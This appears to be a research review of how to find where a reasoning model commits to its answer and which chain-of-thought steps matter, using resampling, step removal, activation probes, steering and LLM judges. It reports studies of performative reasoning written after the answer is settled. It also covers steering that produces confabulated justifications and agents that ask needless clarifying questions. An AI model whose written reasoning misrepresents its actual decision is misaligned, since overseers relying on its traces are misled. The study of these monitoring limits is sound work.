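| 1 | I need the sum of the squares of the two roots. | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
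| 2 | Instead of solving for the roots, I can use their sum and product. | 0.70 | +0.50 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 3 | The sum is −3 and the product is −5. | 0.72 | +0.02 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| 4 | So I need (−3)² − 2 × 5. | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Wait, the product is negative, so the second term should be + 2 × 5. | 0.98 | +0.26 | 0.95 | +0.65 |
| 6 | That makes 9 + 10, so the answer is 19. | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 | +0.03 |

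Resampling identifies step 2 as the decision point. On its own, the model usually solves for the roots, makes mistakes with the square roots and ends with a wrong answer. Once it has chosen the better method, it reaches the correct answer, 19, in 70% of continuations.

Forced answering marks step 5 as the decision point. After step 2 the model has a good plan but no numbers, so if it is made to answer immediately, it does little better than guessing. Step 5 corrects the sign, which leaves only a simple addition, and the forced-answer probability rises from 0.30 to 0.95.

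Step 6 has little importance in either causal test, because by then the model was almost certain to write it. A reader looking for where the trace settles on an answer would probably still pick that step, the first to contain the number 19.

Step 4 contains a mistake but has an advantage of zero. The model tends to make this mistake and usually catches it later, so writing it down doesn't change its chance of reaching 19. Step 5 has an advantage of 0.26 because the model would have failed to reach 19 in 28% of continuations. With a threshold of 0.1 and enough continuations to be confident, steps 2 and 5 are both consequential.

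The choice of formula also affects how important a step appears. If all the wrong answers count as a single outcome, the KL divergence is 0.53 for step 2 and 0.52 for step 5. The two steps are about equally important by that measure, even though the advantage of step 2 is nearly twice that of step 5, because the KL divergence gives extra weight to changes that bring the model close to certainty.

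### Removing steps

Another approach is to delete a step from the finished trace and see whether the model still reaches the same answer. In its simplest form, the test measures

L(i) = P(a* | full trace) − P(a* | trace without step i)

This requires forcing one or a few answers for each step. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) applied a test of this kind to four reasoning models and found that at most 8.9% of steps were individually critical. One model had no such steps on a set of easy maths problems. The share was lower on harder problems for three of the four models, probably because those traces were longer and each step was a smaller part of the whole.

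It doesn't follow that a model could do without 90% of its trace. If two steps contain the same intermediate result, removing either one has no effect, but removing both may be fatal. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deal with this by removing steps cumulatively. They look for a short set of steps T that is still enough for the model to answer correctly:

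Sufficiency(T) = (correct answers in K forced completions from T) / K

They use K = 5 and require at least four correct answers. The remaining steps must also form a text that the model could plausibly have written.

Nikankin and colleagues first remove any step that states the answer or is sufficient alone, since the model could copy the answer from it. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models reading a completed trace tend to take the answer from its text without working through the reasoning again. With those steps and everything after the point of sufficiency removed, Nikankin and colleagues could reduce the traces of five models to between 18% and 31% of their steps on average.

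Removing a step and resampling measure different things. Resampling assigns zero advantage to one step in Du and colleagues' logic problem, but deleting that step might well make the answer wrong.

Deleting steps also leaves the model with a text that has gaps and that it did not write. Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, avoids this by keeping the text intact and blocking the model's access to parts of it. The method selects eight points in a trace where the model was uncertain about the next token or its predictions were shifting. At each point, it masks attention to one earlier chunk of text at a time and measures how the next-token predictions change. Because the model does not write new continuations, analyzing a trace takes about 12 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

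In tests on four models, the most influential 5% of chunks accounted for roughly a quarter of the total influence. On 355 of 500 maths problems, effects were stronger at the selected points than at random ones. But the mask blocks only direct access to the masked chunk, and later text may already reflect what that chunk contributed.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe another method that needs little computation. It estimates how much each unit of a trace affects the probability of the units that follow, and the number of passes through the model grows only linearly with the number of units. Both methods save computation by studying the trace the model actually wrote, so they don't show which answer it would have reached by another route, whereas resampling does.

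### Reading the answer from activations

A model's text is the output of a much larger internal computation. As the model processes each token, every layer produces activations, which are numbers that later layers use. If these numbers contain the answer, a researcher may be able to detect it before the model writes it.

The usual tool is a probe. The researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the activations at a chosen layer and token, and labels each example with the answer the model went on to give. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the activations. In its most common form it computes

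p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher tests the probe on new questions. Training requires a set of labelled examples, but after that each prediction takes almost no computation.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUC (also called AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

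Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to decode models' answers from their activations before the reasoning began. They used five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, none trained specifically to reason at length. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a statement about sport is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the activations at the final colon.

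Their probe was simpler than the one above. They averaged the activations for "yes" answers and for "no" answers and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They then scored each new example by how closely its activations pointed in the direction w. The results below are averages over the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before the trace | Change in accuracy from writing a trace |
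|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Social norms | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sports statements | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The probe was nearly perfect on the two tasks where the trace hardly helped. It was weakest on logical deduction, where the models apparently worked out more of the answer as they wrote. One would expect this pattern if the probe detects an answer the model already has.

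That answer was not always final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with a trace containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. A probe can therefore find the answer a model would give if stopped, even though contrary reasoning could still change it.

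### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction w affected the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations as the model wrote:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". Pushing hard enough in any direction can damage the model's reasoning and make it guess, which on a yes-or-no question would change about half of its answers. So for comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

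Steering along w changed more answers than steering in random directions did, and the gap was widest in the larger models. Sometimes the model supported its new answer with a made-up fact, in one case that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning was correct but the conclusion did not follow from it. Steering produced both the claim about Messi and the answer, though a reader would take the claim as the reason for the answer.

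The experiment doesn't fully establish that the early activations determined the answer. Cox and colleagues intervened at every token the model wrote, including the answer itself, so some of the effect may have come from changing the final choice directly. They acknowledge that separating the two effects would require stopping the intervention before the answer.

The result also failed to carry over to GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe was much less accurate on three of the four tasks. On anachronisms it still predicted the answer in advance with an AUC above 0.9, but steering along the direction it used had barely more effect than the random pushes. They suggest that training a model to reason makes its answer depend more on the text of its trace.

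Other reasoning models have been easier to steer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a calculator or a music player's volume control. A probe predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. Its accuracy dipped soon after the reasoning started and recovered by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

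At the strongest settings, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the model was steered. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. After steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

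Together, the two studies suggest that some decisions exist before the trace and influence what follows, even in reasoning models. It is unclear how common this is. The decision to call a tool is also a special case, because a reader could often predict it by checking whether the prompt lists a suitable tool.

### Decodable does not mean causal

A probe might succeed for the same reason as that careful reader. Activations contain a lot of information about the prompt, so if the prompt makes the answer predictable, a probe can predict it without detecting a decision. Training a second classifier on the text alone would help check for this.

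In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) ran this check on agents that ask unnecessary questions. A user might write "Ship the Sam draft now" when there is only one draft for Sam, and the agent would still ask which draft to send. Four of the five models asked such questions on 84–90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%.

Probes predicted whether an agent would ask or act with an AUC between 0.997 and 1.0. But on Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models tested, a classifier given only the prompt's content scored between 0.93 and 0.99. The models always chose their most likely output, so the prompt fully determined the decision, and anything that represented the prompt well enough could predict it. Zavattari and colleagues concluded that the probes' near-perfect scores proved very little.

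They then intervened at the last token before the reply. If d is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced the activations h with

h′ = h + (c − h · d)d

This sets the position along d to a chosen value c and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. In the milder version, c was the average for cases where the agent had acted. In the stronger version, c was past that average by the full distance between the two groups.

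| Model | Questions turned into actions, stronger version | Milder version | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

The intervention provides evidence that the probe's accuracy could not. That evidence is a little weaker than the first column suggests, because Zavattari and colleagues tested random directions only at the milder setting, where the probe's direction changed at most 20% of decisions in four of the models. On Gemma they also tried a direction for output style, obtained by instructing the model always or never to ask questions. At the milder setting, this direction changed all 76 decisions, while the probe's direction changed 9. So even a direction that changes a decision may not be the one the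 model mainly relies on.

The clearest warning came from a second probe, which detected whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. In four of the models, this representation was correct even when the agent asked an unnecessary question. Zavattari and colleagues intervened on the representation in two models. Making the request look clearer removed at most one question in 74, and making clear requests look ambiguous produced one question in 25 attempts. In those two models, the information was readable but had almost no effect on whether they asked a question.

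These agents replied in a single line, so the study locates a decision in the layers of a network, not in a trace. Its check against the text is still useful for traces. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies systems that can choose not to act, trained probes at four points in the reasoning. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, which was not statistically better than the 0.631 of a text-only classifier. At the end it was 0.976. Without the text-only figure, the early scores might have looked like evidence that a decision was already forming.

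Even the late jump needs careful interpretation, because by the end of a trace the activations may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written. A probe at that point could be detecting the stated answer, which a judge could have found by reading the trace.

### Probing for importance

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small probes can predict a sentence's resampling-based importance from the model's activations, using a tiny fraction of the compute that resampling needs. It argues that this makes the importance scores more credible, since they seem to reflect something real in the model's computation. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because activations also encode simple features of the text, such as a sentence's position and type, and importance may partly follow from those.

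Nikankin and colleagues compared probes with methods that used only the text. The probes distinguished important from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model was given each step without the preceding trace, the probes' accuracy fell by 10–20 percentage points. Classifiers based on word counts or sentence embeddings also did worse than the probes, as did a smaller language model trained for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge without special training, reached at most 60%, even with the preceding trace.

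The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because Nikankin and colleagues had produced the labels by tracing influence through the same model's internal computation. They repeated the test with other labels to guard against this. They also compared methods of choosing which steps to remove. The method based on internal signals left the shortest trace in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, but it usually beat removing steps in random order by only two to four percentage points. Gemini's choices did worse than random order in all ten.

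Probes trained on one model's activations could predict which steps were important in another model's traces, which complicates the claim that the text lacks this information. The first model had not produced those traces and received only their text. The text must therefore contain much of the information the probes used, even if a judge that simply answers a prompt fails to extract it.

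## Can a judge tell when a model commits to its answer?

Boppana and colleagues tested whether a judge can tell when a model commits to its answer. They cut reasoning traces at many points and used three methods to predict the model's final answer from each partial trace: a judge read the text, a probe used the model's activations, and forced answering made the model answer immediately. If the text reveals commitment as it happens, the judge should start predicting correctly at about the same point as the other two methods.

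### Three predictions from the same partial trace

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Both models answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mainly test recall in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question has four options, so each prediction is a letter from A to D.

An ordinary probe applied to a single token predicted R1's final answer letter on MMLU-Redux only 32% of the time, barely better than chance. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far. Its accuracy averaged 88% across all positions in the trace. The same probe scored 68% on GPQA-Diamond without further training.

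The judge was Gemini-2.5-Flash. It received the question, the options and the partial trace, and the prompt asked which answer the model was "most likely" to choose if it continued. The rest of the prompt restricted what the judge could use as evidence:

- It must not solve the question itself.
- It must not assume that the model favours an option because the trace mentions or analyses it, since models often review every option early on.
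- It should look for "directional cues", such as "so this seems correct" in favour of an option or "we can rule this out" against one.
- It should answer "N/A" if no such signal is visible yet. The prompt adds: "It is better to be cautious and return "N/A" than to guess too early."

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were already accurate at the start of the trace, while the judge caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose:

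| Model and questions | Probe against judge | Forced answering against judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures measure differences in slope, not in accuracy. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the slopes at intervals of 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences between the methods. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from 40% to 80% over a trace while a judge's rises from 25% to 65%. Both have gained 40 points, so the measure is zero, even though the judge was 15 points behind throughout. The 0.012 for R1 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the judge improved at about the same rate as the probe, though the probe was somewhat more accurate.

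Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, with no change in the probe's confidence.

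The pattern also depended on model size. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Early in the trace, the gap between probe and judge was generally smaller for the distilled models than for the full R1, probably because they had to work out answers that R1 could recall.

### Hidden commitment or a cautious judge?

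There is good evidence that R1 had many of its MMLU-Redux answers early. Forced answering and the probe work differently, but both found the answer near the start. Boppana and colleagues also tried cutting each trace where the probe reached 95% confidence and taking the probe's answer, which kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

It is less clear how much of the judge's delay comes from the text and how much from the prompt. The judge could accept a remark that an option seemed right, even without an explicit answer, but it had to ignore weaker hints, such as which option the model discussed longest, and answer "N/A" when in doubt. The other two methods always named a letter, and with four options even a guess matches the final letter about a quarter of the time. An "N/A" can never match and presumably counted as a miss.

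The ban on solving the question may matter even more. MMLU-Redux questions are mostly easy for a strong model, so without the ban Gemini could probably have predicted many of R1's answers from the question alone. The probe had no such restriction. Its input activations contain information about the question, and it was trained on thousands of R1's answers, while the judge was given no examples.

To address this concern, Boppana and colleagues trained a second probe on random labels, and it scored only 28%. They took this as evidence that the real probe was reading information already in the model rather than solving the questions itself. The control is weak because no probe can learn to predict random labels on new questions, however much it can compute. A classifier that saw only the question would have been a better comparison.

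The contrast between the two sets of questions is good evidence that R1 had its answer earlier on easy questions, but it also doesn't show how early a less restricted judge could have found that answer. The judge used the same prompt for both sets. Even if that prompt made it cautious, the gap could still differ between them because the measure compares slopes. On MMLU-Redux the probe started high and had little room to improve, while on GPQA-Diamond it started low and rose along with the judge.

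Two further runs would help separate the explanations. In one, the judge would give a probability for each option at every step and could not abstain. In the other, it would see only the question and the options. If seeing the partial trace did not improve the judge's forecasts, the early text would contain little usable evidence of the model's choice. Boppana and colleagues report neither run. Their results therefore support the claim that R1 often has an answer before its text leans towards one, but the size of the gap is specific to this judge and prompt.

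### When an early answer does not last

Commitment also requires that further reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which the answer changed. A question asked for the output of a print statement in Python 3, and the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options using Python 2 syntax. At step 38 R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Dating commitment by the probe's first confident reading would have placed it before this switch.

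*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from addition problems, using three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one experiment with 100 problems, two of the stages answered 98% and 99% correctly without writing any reasoning. When they had to answer after two thirds of a trace, they got only 17–22% right. With the complete trace, they got 89–96% right.

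A model can evidently have the answer at the start and fail to give it halfway through. In the middle of an addition, the text is full of partial sums and single digits, and a model forced to answer then may give one of those instead. The right answer could still be recoverable from its activations, and Dalton does not conclude that the model forgets it. Boppana and colleagues saw something similar in two of their distilled models, where forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace.

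Dalton then applied a strict definition of commitment. If A_j is 1 when the forced answer at point j is correct and 0 otherwise, the commitment point is

k* = the earliest k for which A_j = 1 at every later point j ≥ k

Dalton gave each of three models partial traces written by itself and by the other two, on 77 problems with four or six digits. For every combination of writer and reader, at most 18.8% of cases had reached stable commitment halfway through the trace. The figure was at most 44.4% at 80% of the way through, and ranged from 40.0% to 84.4% at the end. A rule that took the first correct answer as the commitment point would often have put that point at the start of the trace.

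The written reasoning could also override the model's early answer. On ten problems, the model from the first training stage answered correctly without reasoning but had written a trace that ended in a wrong answer. When Dalton gave it the complete trace, it repeated the wrong answer all ten times. The model from the last stage did so seven times.

Dalton presents these results as a qualification to the findings about R1. They are a good reason to be careful about what "early" answers mean, but they don't overturn those findings, because Olmo is far smaller than R1, adding numbers column by column fills a trace with misleading digits, and Dalton's definition tracks the correct answer instead of the model's own. Also, in 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence in R1's answer stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. Those traces are much better candidates for real early commitment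 than traces with a single confident reading.

A model has committed to an answer only if the answer stays stable. A judge that reads a partial trace can't see whether it will, because that depends on text the model has not yet written. Zhang and colleagues needed the finished response to determine when the model had committed. When they tried simple rules that could run while the model was writing, the rules sometimes stopped too soon. They got better results after calibrating the rules on similar tasks. They also had access to the model's exact probabilities, which a judge does not have.

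### Inflection points as signs of a change of mind

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini read whole traces and mark inflection points, such as backtracking. They told it to be conservative and flag only "genuine course changes". If these labels track changes in the reasoning model's belief, they could help a judge tell when that model had not yet committed to an answer.

The researchers called a trace highly confident if the probe's confidence in its top answer was at least 90% throughout. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, Gemini marked 0.020 inflection points per step in highly confident traces and 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Most inflection points were reconsiderations, in which the model questioned something it had already written.

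Inflection points were about twice as common when the probe was less confident. Boppana and colleagues conclude that they usually reflect real uncertainty, and write in their summary that inflection points appear "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. That wording is too strong, because a 100-step trace in which the probe was highly confident would still contain two inflection points on average, compared with four or five when it was less confident. The comparison also adjusts for the number of steps but not for the difficulty of the question, and hard questions could make a model both less confident and more likely to reconsider.

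The labels were even less informative about individual steps. Boppana and colleagues defined a probe shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the top answer's probability from one step to the next, and checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one. For GPT-OSS on the same questions, the rates were 59% after a shift and 35% otherwise. On GPQA-Diamond, the relationship disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. Changing the window size or the shift threshold also changed the results considerably.

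Boppana and colleagues rightly conclude that no simple local rule connects the judge's inflection points to the changes in belief that the probe registers. The judge may have missed some course changes or marked ones that changed nothing, since the researchers report no check of its labels against human readers. The probe may also have registered changes late. Either way, a judge's inflection points can help compare large groups of traces, but a marked "Wait" does not reliably show when the model's belief changed.

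### The largest jump in confidence

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* locates commitment without a judge. Its researchers split each trace into sentences, forced an answer after every one, and recorded the model's confidence p_i in that answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest increase:

Δ_i = p_i − p_{i−1}

i* = the sentence with the largest Δ_i

The largest increase was usually much bigger than any other. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of maths problems, the median ratio between the largest and the second largest was 4.6. (A rule that picks the largest increase will always return a sentence, even when confidence grows gradually, so the ratio is needed to show that the jump is distinctive.)

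The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Across four sets of maths, logic and science questions, gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens in its trace, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%. On average, the boundary was closer to the middle of the trace than to the end. In some traces, there were points before the boundary where the model would have given an answer with some confidence but later dropped it. The researchers call these answers mid-guesses, and they are another reason not to treat a single confident forced answer as commitment.

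To test whether the text after the boundary still mattered, the researchers altered gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They raised or lowered a random share of the numbers by 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

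The earlier text clearly mattered more, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers removed everything after the boundary when they changed numbers before it, but kept the whole trace when they changed later numbers, so the model could still read the undamaged calculation that had led to its answer. The model might have recovered from some of the early errors if it had had the later checks. With half of the later numbers changed, the answer differed in 28% of runs, so a forced answer still depends partly on text after the boundary.

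*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* calls the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. It cautions that these steps may serve purposes its test can't detect, such as preparing the model for a follow-up question.

Their finding about hedging is more directly relevant to a judge. They counted sentences with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" among the first three words, and found similar shares before and after the boundary in all three models. A judge that takes such words to mean the answer is still open will therefore often date commitment too late. The similar shares are compatible with the lower rate of inflection points in R1's confident traces, because Gemini looked for real changes of course, while this count included any sentence with one of the words near its start.

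The results apply only to a selected set of traces. The researchers dropped every trace for a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They also kept only traces that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, which in effect removes traces that end in a wrong answer. They dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, since their confidence measure could not distinguish the two. This affected about 9% of traces on average, but 57% of gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

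These exclusions make the boundary easier to measure, but they leave out the traces in which commitment comes earliest. R1's trace about the "New World Order" would not have qualified, because the model apparently had the answer before it began. This may partly explain why difficulty mattered less in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* than in the study by Boppana and colleagues.

The researchers did not record where the text first stated the answer, so their results can't be used to calculate how late a judge would be. They also trained probes on their own labels to recognise the boundary from activations. The probes usually fired at the boundary or somewhat later, but they picked out the exact sentence in at most 27% of traces, so it would be unreasonable to fail a judge for missing the boundary by a sentence or two.

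### Comparing commitment with the written answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) dated both events. They studied nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems, checking at every step whether the model had internally settled on the answer and whether the text had reached it.

For the internal event they used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next token. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer's probability was above 0.3. For the written event, a program checked whether the correct answer, or a variant of it, had appeared anywhere in the text so far. They then calculated

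agreement = (steps where both answers are "yes" or both are "no") / (all steps)

On average, the two matched on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4.4% on a set of graph-planning problems for Qwen2.5-32B to 91.6% on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

The 61.9% figure comes from comparing an internal signal with a search for a string of characters. No judge took part, so the figure does not measure how well a judge finds commitment. The search can make mistakes that a judge could probably avoid, because a judge can tell a list of options from a conclusion. For example, a model may mention the correct option while listing all four, long before it endorses that option, and the search would count this as reaching the answer.

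Using the correct answer instead of the model's own causes another problem. If the model never finds the correct answer, that answer's probability may stay low and its string may never appear. Both questions then get a "no" at every step, and the trace scores 100% agreement even if the model settled on a wrong answer long before stating it. High agreement can therefore occur when the model fails the task as well as when it states its answer promptly.

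The mismatches also went in both directions. The internal signal usually came first on the maths problems and some of the logic problems, but the string tended to appear first on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues suggest that models retrieve an answer to a knowledge question before writing the reasons for it, but a program that counts every mention of the correct option could produce the same pattern.

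Li and colleagues report that 58.0% of the mismatches they detected were "confabulated steps", which they describe as text written after the model had settled on its answer. Their criterion is broader than that description, requiring only a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02 in the answer's probability, so it can also include a step where the probability stays low after the string has appeared. Every mismatch from Gemma 3 27B fell into this category because the model compresses its output probabilities and none of the other detectors fired. Excluding that model lowered the overall figure only slightly, to 56.5%.

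Their intervention is better evidence that some late text has little effect. Replacing a confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points. In a separate test, cutting traces at confabulated steps gave better accuracy than cutting at neighbouring steps on several tasks with simple answers, but made no difference on harder maths and science problems.

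Three language models acted as judges in one part of the study, but their task was to assign one of five types of mismatch to each of 300 cases, not to find the step where the answer first appeared. Any two judges agreed on 77–82% of cases, yet the three judges' majority label matched the algorithm's in only 24%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that late, empty reasoning looks like ordinary reasoning to a reader. They may be right, but the judges labeled whole cases while the main analysis counted individual steps, and the categories overlap heavily. According to the appendix, the judges also received a summary of signals from the researchers' pipeline, so this was not a clean test of what a reader can tell from the text alone.

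### Which event a judge can find

The studies differ in what they count as commitment and in what, if anything, they look for in the text.

| Study | Sign of commitment | Event in the text | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | Probe or forced answer matches the final answer | Text leans towards an option | Judge |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preference for the final answer becomes stable | First readable answer | Program |
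| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | Largest jump in forced-answer confidence | None | |
| Li and colleagues | Probability of the correct answer above 0.3 | Correct answer has appeared | Program |
| Dalton | Forced answer correct from this point on | None | |

A judge should be able to find the stated answer, since it is in the text, and researchers can check the label by reading the sentence. The judge that Cheng and colleagues checked by hand did fairly well at a similar task. *First Try Matters* (2025) used language models to extract candidate answers from 3,427 traces for each of eight reasoning models. The first candidate appeared at similar relative positions regardless of the extractor. This suggests that the task is fairly well defined, though it is evidence of consistency more than accuracy, since the extractors could all make the same mistake.

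The prompt still has to specify which statement counts. *APR* (2026) gives the judge the final answer and asks for the first sentence in which the model reaches it, or "NULL" if there is none. The judge then has a definite target and can distinguish a conclusion from a passing mention. But if the model states an answer, abandons it and later returns to it, the first statement comes before the answer was settled. Cheng and colleagues avoid this error by using the last place where the model proposes an answer, but that can come long after the model first settled on it.

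A judge cannot be expected to detect commitment directly. In the easy traces that Boppana and colleagues studied, the answer was available before the model had written anything that could reveal it. A judge allowed to guess would probably have predicted the answer sooner, but partly by solving the question itself, so a correct guess would not show that the model had settled on an answer. In traces where the answer emerges later, the judge would also have to rule out a later change.

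If the model states its final answer and never revises it, it probably committed no later than that sentence. Finding out how much earlier it committed requires forced answering or another causal test. On GPQA-Diamond, the judge's accuracy on R1's traces rose at nearly the same rate as the probe's, so the delay between committing to an answer and stating it may be short on hard questions. On easy questions, the delay can cover most of the trace. The amount of hedging in the text is a poor guide to how long the delay is.

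## Can a judge tell which steps mattered?

A judge that can't tell when a model commits to an answer might still recognise the steps that led to it. A change of method or a corrected sign is visible in the text, and a judge that reads the whole trace can see what the model did with it afterwards. Two studies from 2026 tested this by measuring the importance of steps with a causal test, then asking a judge to find the important ones. An earlier study gave people a similar task.

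### Labels from repeated continuations

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six maths question sets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition papers, and had small Qwen3 models answer each problem ten times. Their main results are for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode off. They measured each step's advantage by resampling, with the trace's own final answer as the outcome.

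A step counted as consequential only if the change in that answer's probability passed the 0.1 threshold and could be traced to that step alone. Across all the models, the algorithm detected 17,310 changes of level, of which 7,563 met both conditions. The median change among those 7,563 was about 0.31, so most of the labels mark large effects.

To check the labels, Du and colleagues split the 50 continuations from each step into two halves, chose consequential steps using one half and tested them on the other. Between 97% and 99% passed. When they instead compared each step only with its neighbour, 10–36% of the flagged steps passed. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but the strict conditions exclude about a quarter of the changes that were large enough, because those changes could not be attributed to a single step. A judge would get no credit for flagging a step involved in one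 of them.

Only about 2% of steps were consequential. They can also be hard to recognise. Only the second of the two similarly worded self-checks in the geometry problem was consequential.

### PR-AUC and the noise ceiling

When only 2% of steps are consequential, a judge could label 98% of steps correctly by never flagging any. Du and colleagues therefore treated the task as a search. The judge gives every step a score, and the researchers sort the steps from the most to the least important according to the judge. As they go down the list, they track two quantities:

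- precision, the share of steps so far that really are consequential
- recall, the share of all consequential steps that have appeared so far

Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and the area under it is the PR-AUC. A common way to calculate it is

PR-AUC ≈ (1/M) Σ (m / r_m)

where M is the number of consequential steps and r_m is the position in the list of the m-th one to appear. Suppose a trace has two consequential steps and the judge's list puts them in positions 5 and 20. Precision is 1/5 at the first and 2/20 at the second, so the PR-AUC is the average of 0.20 and 0.10, or 0.15. A perfect list scores 1. A random list scores about the base rate, which here is 0.02. (The AUC used for probes is different, because random guessing scores 0.5 on that measure however rare the property is.)

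Even a judge that knew the true importance of every step would not score 1, because the labels are themselves estimates from a limited number of continuations. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach given this noise. Du and colleagues estimated it by splitting the continuations again. They calculated each step's advantage from one half, treated the results as a judge's predictions, and scored them against labels from the other half. This conservative estimate was usually between 0.5 and 0.65. A more optimistic estimate used labels from all 50 continuations, including the half that supplied the predictions.

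The conservative figure may be too low. Estimates from 25 continuations per step are noisy, whereas the labels pool many steps and nearly always stayed the same when rechecked. If the figure is too low, the judges were further from the best possible score than the comparison suggests.

### How the untrained judges scored

Du and colleagues tested four Qwen models as judges, all with thinking mode on. Each judge rated one step at a time by its effect on the chance of reaching the trace's own answer.

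The prompt included a warning that most steps are routine, an instruction to compare the answer's probability before and after the step, and a rule reserving scores near 1 or −1 for steps that decided the outcome alone. The judge also had the correct answer and could see how the trace ended, so it had more information than a live monitor would.

One test set was a held-out fifth of the data from five of the sources, and the other was AMC 23, a set of competition problems.

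| Order of steps | PR-AUC, held-out data | PR-AUC, AMC 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (the base rate) | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| Best judge, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.065 | 0.080 |

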